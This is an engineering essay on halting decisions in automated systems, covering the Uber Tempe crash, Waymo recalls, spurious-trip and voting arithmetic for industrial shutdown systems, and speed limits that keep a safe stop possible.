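On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated driving system was in control, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

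Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration (jerk) faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it began what Uber called "action suppression". It held back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. Uber told investigators that it added the delay to prevent false alarms from causing unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

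If the danger remained after that second, the software calculated whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard just to make the collision less severe.

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the object's classification changed. It also treated objects classed as "other" as stationary. The design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

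| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
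| 1.5 | Other | Partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; action suppression begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds and gradual slowing is planned |
| 0.02 | | Operator takes the steering wheel at 63 km/h |

Uber's braking limits may have done more harm than the one-second delay, which is the best-known part of this sequence. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car 22 metres from Herzberg when suppression began. Stopping in that distance takes a steady deceleration of about 8.4 m/s². Tempe police estimated that the car could reach 9 m/s² on that road, so immediate full braking might just have been enough if the brakes had responded instantly. Uber's limits did not allow such braking. Under the jerk limit, the car needed well over a second to reach 7 m/s², and even without the delay it would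 probably have hit her at 50 km/h or more.

The car had far more room to respond earlier. For over four seconds, the sensors detected something moving across the road, but the software treated it as a new object with no history each time its classification changed. The software's estimate of *p* was therefore far too low, and no halting threshold could have corrected that. The repeated changes were a sign that the software had not reliably identified what was ahead. A rule that slowed the car whenever an object near its path kept changing class would have given it more time to respond, even without a correct classification.

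When the software finally detected the danger, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Braking was worthwhile either way, because *p* in the notation above was close to 1 and a slower impact would have reduced the harm. The NTSB found that the rule against braking hard in unavoidable crashes had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

Uber relied on the operator to make up for these limits. An alert person ready to brake greatly reduces the expected harm of suppressing the automatic brakes, so a second's delay may look reasonable. But the software didn't alert the operator when suppression began. She spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment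 and supervision as contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to react. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes a police re-enactment in which a driver could see an officer standing with a bicycle from at least 194 metres away, almost ten seconds at the test car's speed.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only soften a collision. It also made Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking available while the automated system is driving. Uber had switched both off during testing, although the Volvo system could cut the car's speed by up to 45 km/h to avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian.

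### Needless automatic braking

Uber's engineers had some reason to worry about false alarms, because a car that slows unexpectedly can be hit from behind. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB did not establish how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

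The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, also treats needless braking as a possible defect. In February 2022 it opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about sudden braking with no obstacle. It began a similar inquiry into Honda cars the same month. Tesla had already recalled nearly 12,000 cars in late 2021 because a software update could set off the emergency brakes by mistake.

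Driverless cars have had the same problem. In 2024, the robotaxi company Cruise recalled about 1,200 vehicles over unexpected hard braking. In 2025, Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, recalled 258 vehicles after an investigation into two crashes in which its cars braked suddenly and motorcyclists hit them from behind.

The Tesla complaints amount to fewer than one per thousand cars, though many drivers who experience needless braking never report it. Complaints are also of little use for estimating *S*, because most needless stops cause nothing worse than a fright. An engineer would need to know how often such stops occur and how often someone hits the car from behind. The recalls show that a manufacturer cannot solve the problem by making the brakes more sensitive, since it can face a defect investigation if its cars brake needlessly or if they fail to brake.

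### Floodwater in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). Waymo wrote in its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and proceeded at reduced speed. KTRK's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) identifies the city as San Antonio. No one was injured.

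Waymo recalled all 3,791 vehicles with the software. It said that on faster roads they tended to slow but not stop when they detected a lane that might be too deeply flooded to cross. This missed halt differs from the one in Tempe because the car had detected the relevant hazard, at least as a possibility, but responded too weakly.

Slowing down may have been a poor way to get more information here. A camera or lidar can detect the water's surface from a distance, but the danger depends mainly on depth, and a slower approach reveals little about that until the wheels are in the water. By contrast, a car that slows for a possible pedestrian will usually learn within a second or two whether one is there. For floodwater, stopping or taking another road seems more sensible.

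Waymo did not disclose the water's depth, the probability the software assigned to its being impassable, or the threshold it used, and the space for the cause of the defect is blank. The restriction to faster roads would fit a design that requires stronger evidence where stopping is more dangerous, as in the fast-lane example. It would also fit a car that had less time to react, or software that treated all water as passable at low speed.

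### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also drove into closed lanes on freeways. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted its freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated the software so that, among other things, cars would slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

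*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), so the last three incidents would have happened after the update. They appear to be the three entries on Route 101 near Burlingame that prompted California to act. However, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates those entries to 5 November, which would put them before the update.

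From 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department also cited a car that tried to pass a police traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that patrol cars in a traffic break weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold back the traffic. The hazard ahead, such as debris or a crash, may be well beyond the range of a robotaxi's sensors. The patrol car is then the only evidence of the hazard, and software that treats it as a slow vehicle to overtake will detect a clear road beyond it.

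Waymo also suspended freeway trips in its other markets, and on 19 November it filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The recall for closed freeway lanes had no final remedy at the end of the month. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

The other recall concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. An instruction to stop still applies when a van passes in front of the officer, so the software needs to store it, much as Uber's needed to store where Herzberg had been. Waymo had completed an update for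 this fault on 6 November.

The public documents do not show what the cars detected before they entered the closed lanes. In the filing for the earlier freeway recall, Waymo attributed the entries to wrongly giving priority to other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. A car that does not recognise the zone has too low a value of *p* and needs better detection. Better detection would not help a car that recognises the zone but enters it to avoid something else, because that car has compared the harms wrongly. Waymo changed the software to address both faults, so the change does not show how many cars had each one. In Tempe, by contrast, investigators published an almost second-by-second record of what the software had detected.

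Waymo's temporary remedies for the floods and the freeways both involved deciding earlier. It used weather-related restrictions and map changes to keep cars away from roads that might flood, and it took cars off freeways altogether. Declining a freeway trip before it starts leaves no one stopped in a fast lane, so *S* is small for each trip and even a low probability of trouble can justify it. However, the restriction greatly reduces availability because it applies to every freeway trip, though almost none would have met a closed lane. California will lift its ban only when Waymo can show that its cars detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

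### When nobody knows the numbers

The threshold depends on three uncertain numbers. Real hazards are rare, so estimates of *p* rest on few cases. *C* may include a death, which is hard to put a number on, and *S* depends on whether the driver behind is paying attention. In the worked example, an error in the hazard rate alone can change the decision. If hazards occur in 1 of 10,000 encounters instead of 1 of 100,000, about 9% of alarms are real, and the car should halt even in the fast lane. If hazards occur in 1 of a million encounters, only 0.1% of alarms are real, and the car should not halt even on the quiet street.

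Every fixed default assumes values for these numbers, even if nobody has estimated them. In the original example, halting at every alarm is right only if *C* is at least about 100 times *S*, and ignoring every alarm is right only if *C* is less than that. Uber's one-second delay was reasonable only if false emergencies were so common, or the operator so dependable, that the needless manoeuvres it prevented outweighed the braking it lost. Boeing's reliance on a single angle-of-attack sensor depended on an estimate of how pilots would respond. Writing such assumptions down lets others challenge them.

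The decision may also need less precision than the objection implies, because the designer only has to know which side of the threshold *p* is on. In the example, *p* is about five times the threshold on the quiet street and about a fifth of it in the fast lane, so a threefold error in any one of the numbers would change neither decision. If the engineers consider 0.1%, 1% and 9% equally likely values of *p* after an alarm, they can use the average, about 3.4%, which again favours halting on the street and continuing in the lane. Because the highest value dominates that average, uncertainty about a rare hazard tends to favour halting more than a single best guess would.

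The reply is weaker when the designers cannot even bound the numbers, or when the harms fall on different people. A spurious halt mostly endangers and delays the passengers and the drivers behind, while a missed halt may kill a pedestrian who gets nothing from the trip. Adding these harms hides that difference. A company that loses money whenever its cars stop also has an incentive to set *S* high. So a regulator might reasonably insist on a fixed rule, such as never entering a closed lane on the car's own judgement, even if a calculation would sometimes favour an exception.

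Fixed rules are also faster to run and easier to test. Designers can combine the two approaches by working out the thresholds in advance for each kind of road and hazard, then giving the car a short list of rules. By default, the car would halt on the quiet street, while in the fast lane it would slow down early and keep going. The designers would have to revise the list when records from the road show that an estimate was wrong.

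## Redundant sensors and voting in industrial shutdown systems

Process plants adopted fixed rules for halting long before driverless cars existed. An oil refinery has a control system that keeps pressures, temperatures and levels where the operators want them. It also has a separate *safety instrumented system*, which takes the plant to a safe state when the control system can't keep it within limits. The safety system consists of sensors, a computer called a logic solver, and devices that act on the process, usually valves.

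*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) describes a pipeline that can withstand 139 bar upstream but only 48 bar downstream. Three transmitters measure the pressure. When at least two read 48 bar, the logic solver closes two shutdown valves, either of which can stop the flow. The engineers set the limit in advance, so nobody estimates the probability of a hazard while the plant is running.

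This works because stopping is usually safe in such a plant. Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Safety Instrumented Systems* that many hazards in oil and gas facilities escalate quickly if the process keeps running. Exceptions include chemical reactions that have to finish before the plant can stop, and nuclear reactors, which need cooling after shutdown.

### Why a cut wire stops the plant

A typical shutdown valve has a spring that pushes it closed and compressed air that holds it open. A small electric valve keeps the air in while it receives current. To stop the flow, the logic solver switches off the current, which lets the air escape and the spring close the valve. A power cut, a broken wire or a lost air supply has the same effect. This principle, also used in Robinson's track circuit, is called de-energise to trip.

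Tripping a plant by cutting the current suits electrical parts better than mechanical ones. Foord and Howard, in *Energise to trip?*, cite data in which about 90% of relay failures leave the circuit open, which trips the plant. Valves tend to fail in ways that can prevent a full shutdown. In the same data, 60% of valve failures are leaks through a closed valve and 20% are sticking. Cutting the current does not free a stuck valve.

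A cut sensor wire does not always cause a shutdown. A pressure transmitter commonly reports its reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, and a cut wire drops that current to zero. In a system that trips at high pressure, a simple comparison would treat zero as very low pressure and keep the plant running. The logic solver therefore needs a range check, and the programmer has to decide how the system should respond to a reading outside the range.

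Foord and Howard describe another solution, a reverse-acting transmitter whose current falls as the pressure rises. A dead signal then looks like high pressure and trips the plant without extra diagnostics. But everyone who maintains the transmitter has to remember that it works backwards.

### Systems that need power to act

Some protective actions are too dangerous to happen whenever a wire breaks. A carbon dioxide fire-suppression system floods a room with enough gas to put out a fire and to kill anyone inside. Designers therefore usually make the system release gas only when a current is switched on, an arrangement called energise to trip.

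Voting among redundant sensors reduces false releases of fire-suppression gas but does not rule them out. In July 1998, workers at a US Department of Energy laboratory in Idaho were opening circuit breakers for maintenance when the building's carbon dioxide system discharged without a warning alarm, killing one of them. A physical lock on the gas supply would have protected them even if the electronics signaled a release.

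A broken wire in an energised system can also go unnoticed, as in Robinson's first signal, perhaps until there is a fire. Designers can detect a break by constantly running a current through the release circuit that is too weak to open the valve. They can also add batteries and a second cable. Lundteigen recommends such backup supplies for any device that cannot reach its safe state without power.

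Foord and Howard conclude that energised designs can work but are more complex, and there are more ways to get them wrong. They also point out that some systems that mainly de-energise to trip contain parts that need power to act.

### Four ways to count the votes

The designer of a system with more than one sensor has to decide how many must signal a shutdown before the plant stops. Engineers write "two out of three" as 2oo3. The four most common arrangements respond to a single faulty sensor as follows.

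| Voting | The plant trips when | One sensor misses a real hazard | One sensor raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | The only sensor calls for it | Missed halt | Spurious trip |
| 1oo2 | Either sensor calls for it | Plant still trips | Spurious trip |
| 2oo2 | Both sensors call for it | Missed halt | Plant keeps running |
| 2oo3 | Any two sensors call for it | Plant still trips | Plant keeps running |

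Voting also applies to shutdown valves, where it depends on how they are piped together. Two valves in a row on the same pipe are 1oo2, because the flow stops if either one closes, even by mistake.

### How often each arrangement fails

Let *L* be one sensor's rate of undetected dangerous failures (the earlier λ_DU). Technicians find these failures by testing the sensor at intervals of *T*. The *average probability of failure on demand* is the chance that the protection is not working when a real hazard occurs.

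The probability that a single sensor has failed by time *t* is about *Lt*. This rises from zero just after a test to *LT* just before the next one, so the average is *LT*/2. A 1oo2 pair loses its protection only when both sensors have failed, which has a probability of (*Lt*)² and averages (*LT*)²/3. A 2oo2 pair loses its protection when either sensor has failed, so its average is twice that of a single sensor, or *LT*. A 2oo3 group loses its protection when any two sensors have failed, and each of the three possible pairs contributes (*LT*)²/3, for a total of (*LT*)².

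A spurious trip occurs when sensors fail in the safe direction, signaling an unneeded shutdown. If each sensor fails this way at a rate of *s* and takes time *R* to repair, a single sensor causes spurious trips at a rate of *s*, and a 1oo2 pair at 2*s*. In a 2oo2 pair, the first failure occurs at a rate of 2*s*, but the plant trips only if the other sensor also fails before the first is repaired, which has a probability of about *sR*. The trip rate is therefore about 2*s*²*R*. With 2oo3, any of the three sensors can fail first and either of the other two can fail second, so the rate is about 3*s* × 2*sR* = 6*s*²*R*.

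Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* gives the same four formulas for failure on demand. The formulas also agree with IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) sets out the standard's longer versions, which reduce to these four when one leaves out detected failures, repair time and shared causes. Ye derives the spurious-trip formulas and notes that the standards do not supply any.

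Suppose *L* is 0.000001 per hour, *T* is 8,760 hours (one year), *s* is 0.000005 per hour and *R* is 8 hours.

| Voting | Average probability of failure on demand | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | *LT*/2 = 0.0044 | *s*: one in 23 years |
| 1oo2 | (*LT*)²/3 = 0.000026 | 2*s*: one in 11 years |
| 2oo2 | *LT* = 0.0088 | 2*s*²*R*: one in 285,000 years |
| 2oo3 | (*LT*)² = 0.000077 | 6*s*²*R*: one in 95,000 years |

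The 1oo2 pair gives the best protection but twice as many spurious trips as a single sensor. Each pair trips needlessly only about once in 11 years, but a large plant may have hundreds of these functions, and 200 of them would cause 17 or 18 needless trips a year. The 2oo2 pair almost never trips by mistake, but it is twice as likely as a single sensor to miss a real hazard. The 2oo3 group is three times as likely as the 1oo2 pair to fail on demand, but it is still nearly 60 times better than a single sensor and almost eliminates spurious trips, so it is the usual compromise where the plant can afford a third sensor.

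The 95,000-year figure depends heavily on the eight-hour repair time. *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, gives a spurious-trip formula that uses the test interval instead, which suits a sensor whose false vote goes unnoticed until the next test. With the same failure rate and yearly tests, the 2oo3 group would trip needlessly about once in 190 years. A 2oo3 group therefore needs an alarm for when one sensor disagrees with the other two, and somebody who acts on it.

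### Failures that the sensors share

The figures above are valid only if the sensors fail independently, which they often don't. A technician may calibrate all three sensors from the same wrong instruction, or the thin tubes that connect the sensors to the process may all freeze on the same night. Engineers call these *common-cause failures* and usually model them by assuming that a fixed fraction β of each sensor's failures affects every sensor in the group at once.

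For 2oo3, the average probability of failure on demand becomes

((1 − β)*LT*)² + β*LT*/2

The second term is the single-sensor formula multiplied by β. Shared failures behave like one extra sensor that the whole system depends on, however many sensors there are.

| Common-cause share | 1oo2 | 2oo3 | Part of the 2oo3 figure due to common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000026 | 0.000077 | 0% |
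| 5% | 0.00024 | 0.00029 | 76% |
| 15% | 0.00068 | 0.00071 | 92% |

With a 5% share, the 2oo3 group is only about 15 times better than a single sensor, instead of nearly 60. Common causes also account for almost all its spurious trips. If 5% of the safe failures are shared as well, the group trips needlessly once in about 455 years. (The two shares need not be equal. A jammed valve can fail to close when needed, for instance, but jamming won't make it close by mistake.)

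Common-cause failures strengthen the case for 2oo3 over 1oo2. When they are included, 2oo3 is about 20% more likely than 1oo2 to fail when a shutdown is needed, rather than three times as likely, while 1oo2 still trips needlessly about once every 11 years.

Assuming that 5% of failures have a common cause may be optimistic. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It suggests a common-cause share of 15% for transmitters and 12% for shutdown valves, compared with 6% and 5% in an industry handbook. The results varied a lot between installations, and some had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups, so an average share is a weak guide to any particular plant. The study still suggests that many earlier calculations were too favourable.

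Adding more identical sensors does little about failures that have a shared cause. Removing that cause, for example by heating the connecting tubes, is more useful, as is using sensors that work on different principles. Having different people calibrate the sensors on different days also helps.

Voting is equally weak against a misleading scene. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* mentions a fire detector responding to reflected sunlight as if it were a flame. If three detectors of the same type face the same reflection, all three may vote for fire. This is a functional insufficiency, so β may not include it.

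The valve can also limit the benefit of redundant sensors. Suppose the 2oo3 group controls a single valve with the same *L* and *T* as one sensor, and the logic solver's own failures are negligible. The sensor group's and valve's failure probabilities add up to about 0.0047, nearly all of it from the valve. With one sensor the total was 0.0088, so using three only roughly halves it. Adding a second valve in the same pipe, with the same 5% common-cause share, lowers the total to about 0.0005.

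The published edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3* lists new requirements on common-cause failures and diagnostic functions in the second part. The related process-industry standard is IEC 61511, and the set that IEC (2026) sells still contains the 2016 edition of the main part, with a 2017 amendment.

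### When one sensor is known to be faulty

Transmitters test themselves, and the designer must decide how the logic solver treats the vote of a transmitter that reports a fault. In a group of three sensors where two votes stop the plant, the logic solver can count the faulty sensor as a vote to trip. Either of the other two can then stop the plant, so the group becomes 1oo2. If the logic solver ignores the faulty sensor but still requires two votes, the group becomes 2oo2. The designer can also have the plant stop as soon as any sensor reports a fault.

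Lundteigen favours falling back to 1oo2 because it is more reliable than 2oo2. With the figures above and a 5% common-cause share, a 2oo2 pair is about 36 times as likely as a 1oo2 pair to miss a real hazard. However, 1oo2 is more likely to cause a spurious trip while the third sensor is out of service. That risk is only about 1 in 12,500 over an eight-hour repair, but about 1 in 140 if the spare part takes a month to arrive, which may start to matter in a plant that is hazardous to restart.

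Stopping at the first detected fault is much more disruptive. Suppose the self-tests detect 90% of dangerous failures, the top of the 70–90% range that Lundteigen gives for sensors. Each sensor's detected dangerous failures then occur at nine times the rate of its undetected ones, or 0.000009 per hour. A plant that stopped whenever one of its three sensors had such a fault would stop about once every four years. Under this rule, the plant stops more often as the diagnostics find more faults.

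When a plant relies on a single sensor and that sensor reports a fault, there are no others to vote, so the plant must either trip or run without protection until the sensor is repaired. If it trips on these detected failures as well as on spurious ones, the interval between needless trips falls from 23 years to about 8. If it keeps running, an eight-hour repair adds 0.00007 to the average probability of failure on demand, from a baseline of 0.0044. A month-long repair adds 0.0066, which more than doubles it.

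The eight-hour figure is low because it averages the risk over years of operation. During those eight hours, the automatic protection is certain to fail if a hazard occurs. Continuing to run the plant is defensible if operators can watch another gauge and stop the plant by hand in time. A known fault is at least easier to manage than the same fault hidden until the next yearly test.

How technicians carry out the repair can matter more than the voting. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a 1oo2 pair with the same *L* and *T* and a repair time of one month. Disconnecting both devices for the whole repair while the plant keeps running adds 0.00146 to the probability of failure on demand, 57 times the contribution from hidden failures. Stopping the plant for the repair adds nothing, because the plant is then in its safe state, but someone has to restart it afterwards.

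### What a needless shutdown costs

IEC 61508 classes a failure that causes a spurious trip as a "safe failure" because the plant normally ends up in its safe state. However, shutting down and restarting can be hazardous. Hot vessels and pipes contract as they cool, and parts of different thickness contract at different rates, which strains the joints. A valve that closes quickly on a moving liquid sends a pressure surge back along the pipe. Repeated shocks like these may crack equipment that would survive a single one. Lundteigen and Rausand add that a spurious valve closure can itself create a hazard, for example by blocking the outlet of a vessel that is still filling.

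Restarting is also risky because operators do more by hand and may have to override some trips temporarily while pressures and flows are outside their normal limits. In March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit after maintenance. The US Chemical Safety Board found that they pumped flammable liquid into a tower for about three hours without letting any out. A miscalibrated transmitter showed the level falling while the tower overfilled, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid escaped through a vent stack and ignited, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

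Shutting down can also be dangerous. At the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, an explosion in April 2018 injured 36 workers during a shutdown for maintenance. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that air had passed through a worn valve and mixed with hydrocarbons in equipment that should have contained no air.

The accidents show what can go wrong during shutdown and restart. A spurious trip puts the plant through both, with less time to prepare. The accidents do not show how much risk one trip adds, because the two operations were planned and neither followed a spurious trip. In the threshold *p* > *S*/*C*, *S* should include the risk of the restart as well as the lost production.

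Ye warns that frequent spurious trips may also lead operators to distrust a safety function and bypass it, temporarily or for good, so that it no longer trips when it should. Partly for this reason, IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a maximum spurious-trip rate for each safety function. Ye finds that engineers often overlook this requirement because they concentrate on the probability of failure on demand.

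### The inhibited alarm on Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded, killing 11 people. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told federal investigators that the general alarm had been "inhibited". The detectors still reported fire and gas to a panel on the bridge, but someone there had to sound the rig-wide alarm manually. Williams said the rig's managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. The US Coast Guard's 2011 investigation report also found that the automatic alarm had been inhibited.

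Transocean, which owned the rig, defended the setting as deliberate and in line with maritime practice, since it let the crew check a local alarm before waking everyone on board. The argument has some merit, because a crew woken by many false alarms may respond slowly to a real one. But the setting also replaced an automatic response with a decision by people who were handling many gas alarms at once. An automatic alarm might not have saved the 11 people who died, most of whom were working on or near the drill floor, where the gas came up, but it could have warned others on board earlier.

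Voting could have addressed the same complaint with less loss of protection. If the general alarm had sounded automatically only when two or more detectors in an area agreed, a large gas cloud would still have woken the crew, but a single faulty detector would not. When operators have to bypass a function, for instance to test a transmitter, Lundteigen notes that IEC 61508 requires continuous monitoring of the outage. Operators must also limit its duration and have other measures in place until the function is back in service.

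## Limiting speed so that a safe stop stays possible

A shutdown system normally either lets the plant run or shuts it down. A vehicle can also slow down, so that it can always stop within the stretch of road its sensors have confirmed to be clear. When spray or darkness shortens that stretch, the vehicle reduces its speed, and it halts only if the stretch shrinks to almost nothing.

### The speed that a clear distance permits

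Let *d* be the confirmed clear distance, *v* the car's speed, *t* its reaction time and *a* its braking deceleration. The car covers *vt* before the brakes act. Braking to rest then takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/(2*a*). The car can stop in time if

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*

Solving for the highest permitted speed gives

*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and firm braking at 5 m/s², the limits are as follows.

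| Clear distance | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 100 m | 105 km/h |
| 40 m | 64 km/h |
| 20 m | 43 km/h |
| 10 m | 28 km/h |
| 5 m | 18 km/h |

Halving the clear distance lowers the limit by only about a third, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. But bad weather can shorten the clear distance and weaken braking at the same time. If spray cuts the clear distance from 40 m to 20 m and the wet road reduces deceleration to 3 m/s², the limit falls from 64 km/h to 34 km/h.

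The formula assumes that whatever lies beyond the clear distance is standing still. On a single-track lane, another car may be approaching at the same speed, so each must be able to stop within half the distance between them. A 40 m view then permits 43 km/h. The formula also depends on the monitors estimating sensing range accurately, since a car that overestimates *d* will drive too fast.

### A pedestrian behind a parked van

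A car may have a clear view 40 m down the lane but no view behind a van parked 10 m ahead. If the car is travelling at 40 km/h when someone steps out from behind the van, the car covers more than half of the 10 m before it starts to brake, and hits the person at about 32 km/h.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three such crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars between October 2023 and April 2024. In one, a city bus hid a car; in another, a delivery truck hid a cyclist; and in the third, a stopped SUV hid a left-turning vehicle. The injuries were minor.

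Applied strictly, the formula uses the distance to the nearest point where a hidden person could enter the lane. That distance falls to zero as the car draws level with the van, so the car would have to stop at every parked van. To avoid this, designers have to assume something about the person, such as a maximum walking speed.

Suppose a person needs a time *T* to get from the edge of the van, where the sensors first detect them, into the car's path. The car must either stop short of that point or get its front past it before the person arrives. The worst moment for the person to appear is when the car is just too close to stop. At a steady speed, the car then needs *t* + *v*/(2*a*) seconds to reach the point, so the condition is

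*v* ≤ 2*a*(*T* − *t*)

If the person walks at 1.5 m/s and the car leaves a gap of 1.5 m beside the van, *T* is one second and the limit is 18 km/h. A child running at 2.8 m/s crosses the same gap in 0.54 seconds, which lowers the limit to little more than 1 km/h. Moving over to leave a 2.8 m gap brings it back to 18 km/h, so a car with room to spare can trade sideways distance for speed. (The person could still walk into the side of the car, which this calculation ignores.)

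*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a similar speed in a hand-written driving rule. The simulated car slows to 4 m/s (14 km/h) before its front bumper reaches the obstruction. If a pedestrian appears, the car waits half a second and then brakes at up to 8 m/s², so it can stop within 3 m. If nobody appears, it holds 4 m/s until it passes the danger point and then speeds up gently. At the rule's rates of braking and acceleration, a car that normally does 40 km/h loses three or four seconds at each van. On a street lined with parked vans, it would never return to 40 km/h.

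### Being at rest before any contact

A crash can become unavoidable well before a car hits anything. Roboticists say a robot is in an inevitable collision state if it will collide with something whatever it does. A car travelling at 64 km/h is in such a state if a wall is 20 m ahead and there is no room to swerve.

A robot often cannot avoid these states in every direction, because it cannot prevent someone from running into it. Many designers therefore aim for passive safety, which means that if a collision does occur, the robot will already have stopped.

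Even this can be too strict for a robot that cannot sense all around itself. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) proposes a weaker condition, passive orientation safety, which makes the robot responsible only for what is in its field of view. The robot must stop before entering any place it had not observed when it chose its path, and everyone outside its view must avoid interfering with it. This is reasonable in a warehouse where all the robots follow the same rules, but a car on a motorway would depend on the drivers behind it to avoid a collision.

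### A stop held in reserve

A planner can keep a car out of states where a collision is inevitable by adopting a new path only if a verified stop follows it. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), the first part of each plan covers the time until the next plan is due, and the second part takes the car to a safe state. The planner checks the plan against the positions that other road users, including hidden ones, could reach.

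If the plan passes, the car drives the first part and stores the second, which brings it to a stop. If the plan fails, the planner tries others that are closer and closer to the stored stop. If those fail too, the car makes the stored stop, which passed the check one cycle earlier. So a car that starts in a safe state always has a safe stop available, as long as the checks are correct.

Nyberg and colleagues simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill, where its view shrinks from 50 m to 15 m. The car plans every 0.2 seconds and can brake at 5 m/s². The table shows five planning cycles for a simplified version that always proposes to hold its speed for one cycle and then brake to a stop.

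| Time | Speed | Clear distance | Distance the new plan needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 14 m/s | 24.0 m | 22.4 m | Plan passes; its stop is stored |
| 0.2 s | 14 m/s | 21.2 m | 22.4 m | Plan fails; stored stop begins |
| 0.4 s | 13 m/s | 18.5 m | 19.5 m | Plan fails; braking continues |
| 0.6 s | 12 m/s | 16.0 m | 16.8 m | Plan fails; braking continues |
| 0.8 s | 11 m/s | 15.0 m | 14.3 m | Plan passes; braking ends |

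At 0.2 seconds, the new plan is 1.2 m too long for the clear distance, but the stored stop needs only 19.6 m and still fits, so the car brakes even though no obstacle has appeared. By 0.8 seconds it has slowed to 40 km/h and its view has stopped shrinking, so it can abandon the stop and drive on.

Nyberg and colleagues compared three versions of their planner on this hill. The first considered only visible obstacles, so it held its speed and could not stop for a stationary car beyond the crest. The second added a check like the one in the table. It drove normally for two seconds, then braked hard whether or not a car was there. If the road was empty, it sped up sharply until the check intervened again. The third planned for the coming loss of view, so it slowed early and never needed the emergency intervention. All three simulations assumed that the car detects everything in its line of sight,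 so the guarantee would not cover a visible pedestrian whom the detector missed.

The safe state at the end of a plan can be one in which the car is still moving. On a motorway, *SanDRA* (2025) allows the plan to end with the car under the control of a proven adaptive cruise controller, which can follow the car ahead at a safe distance indefinitely.

### Simplex

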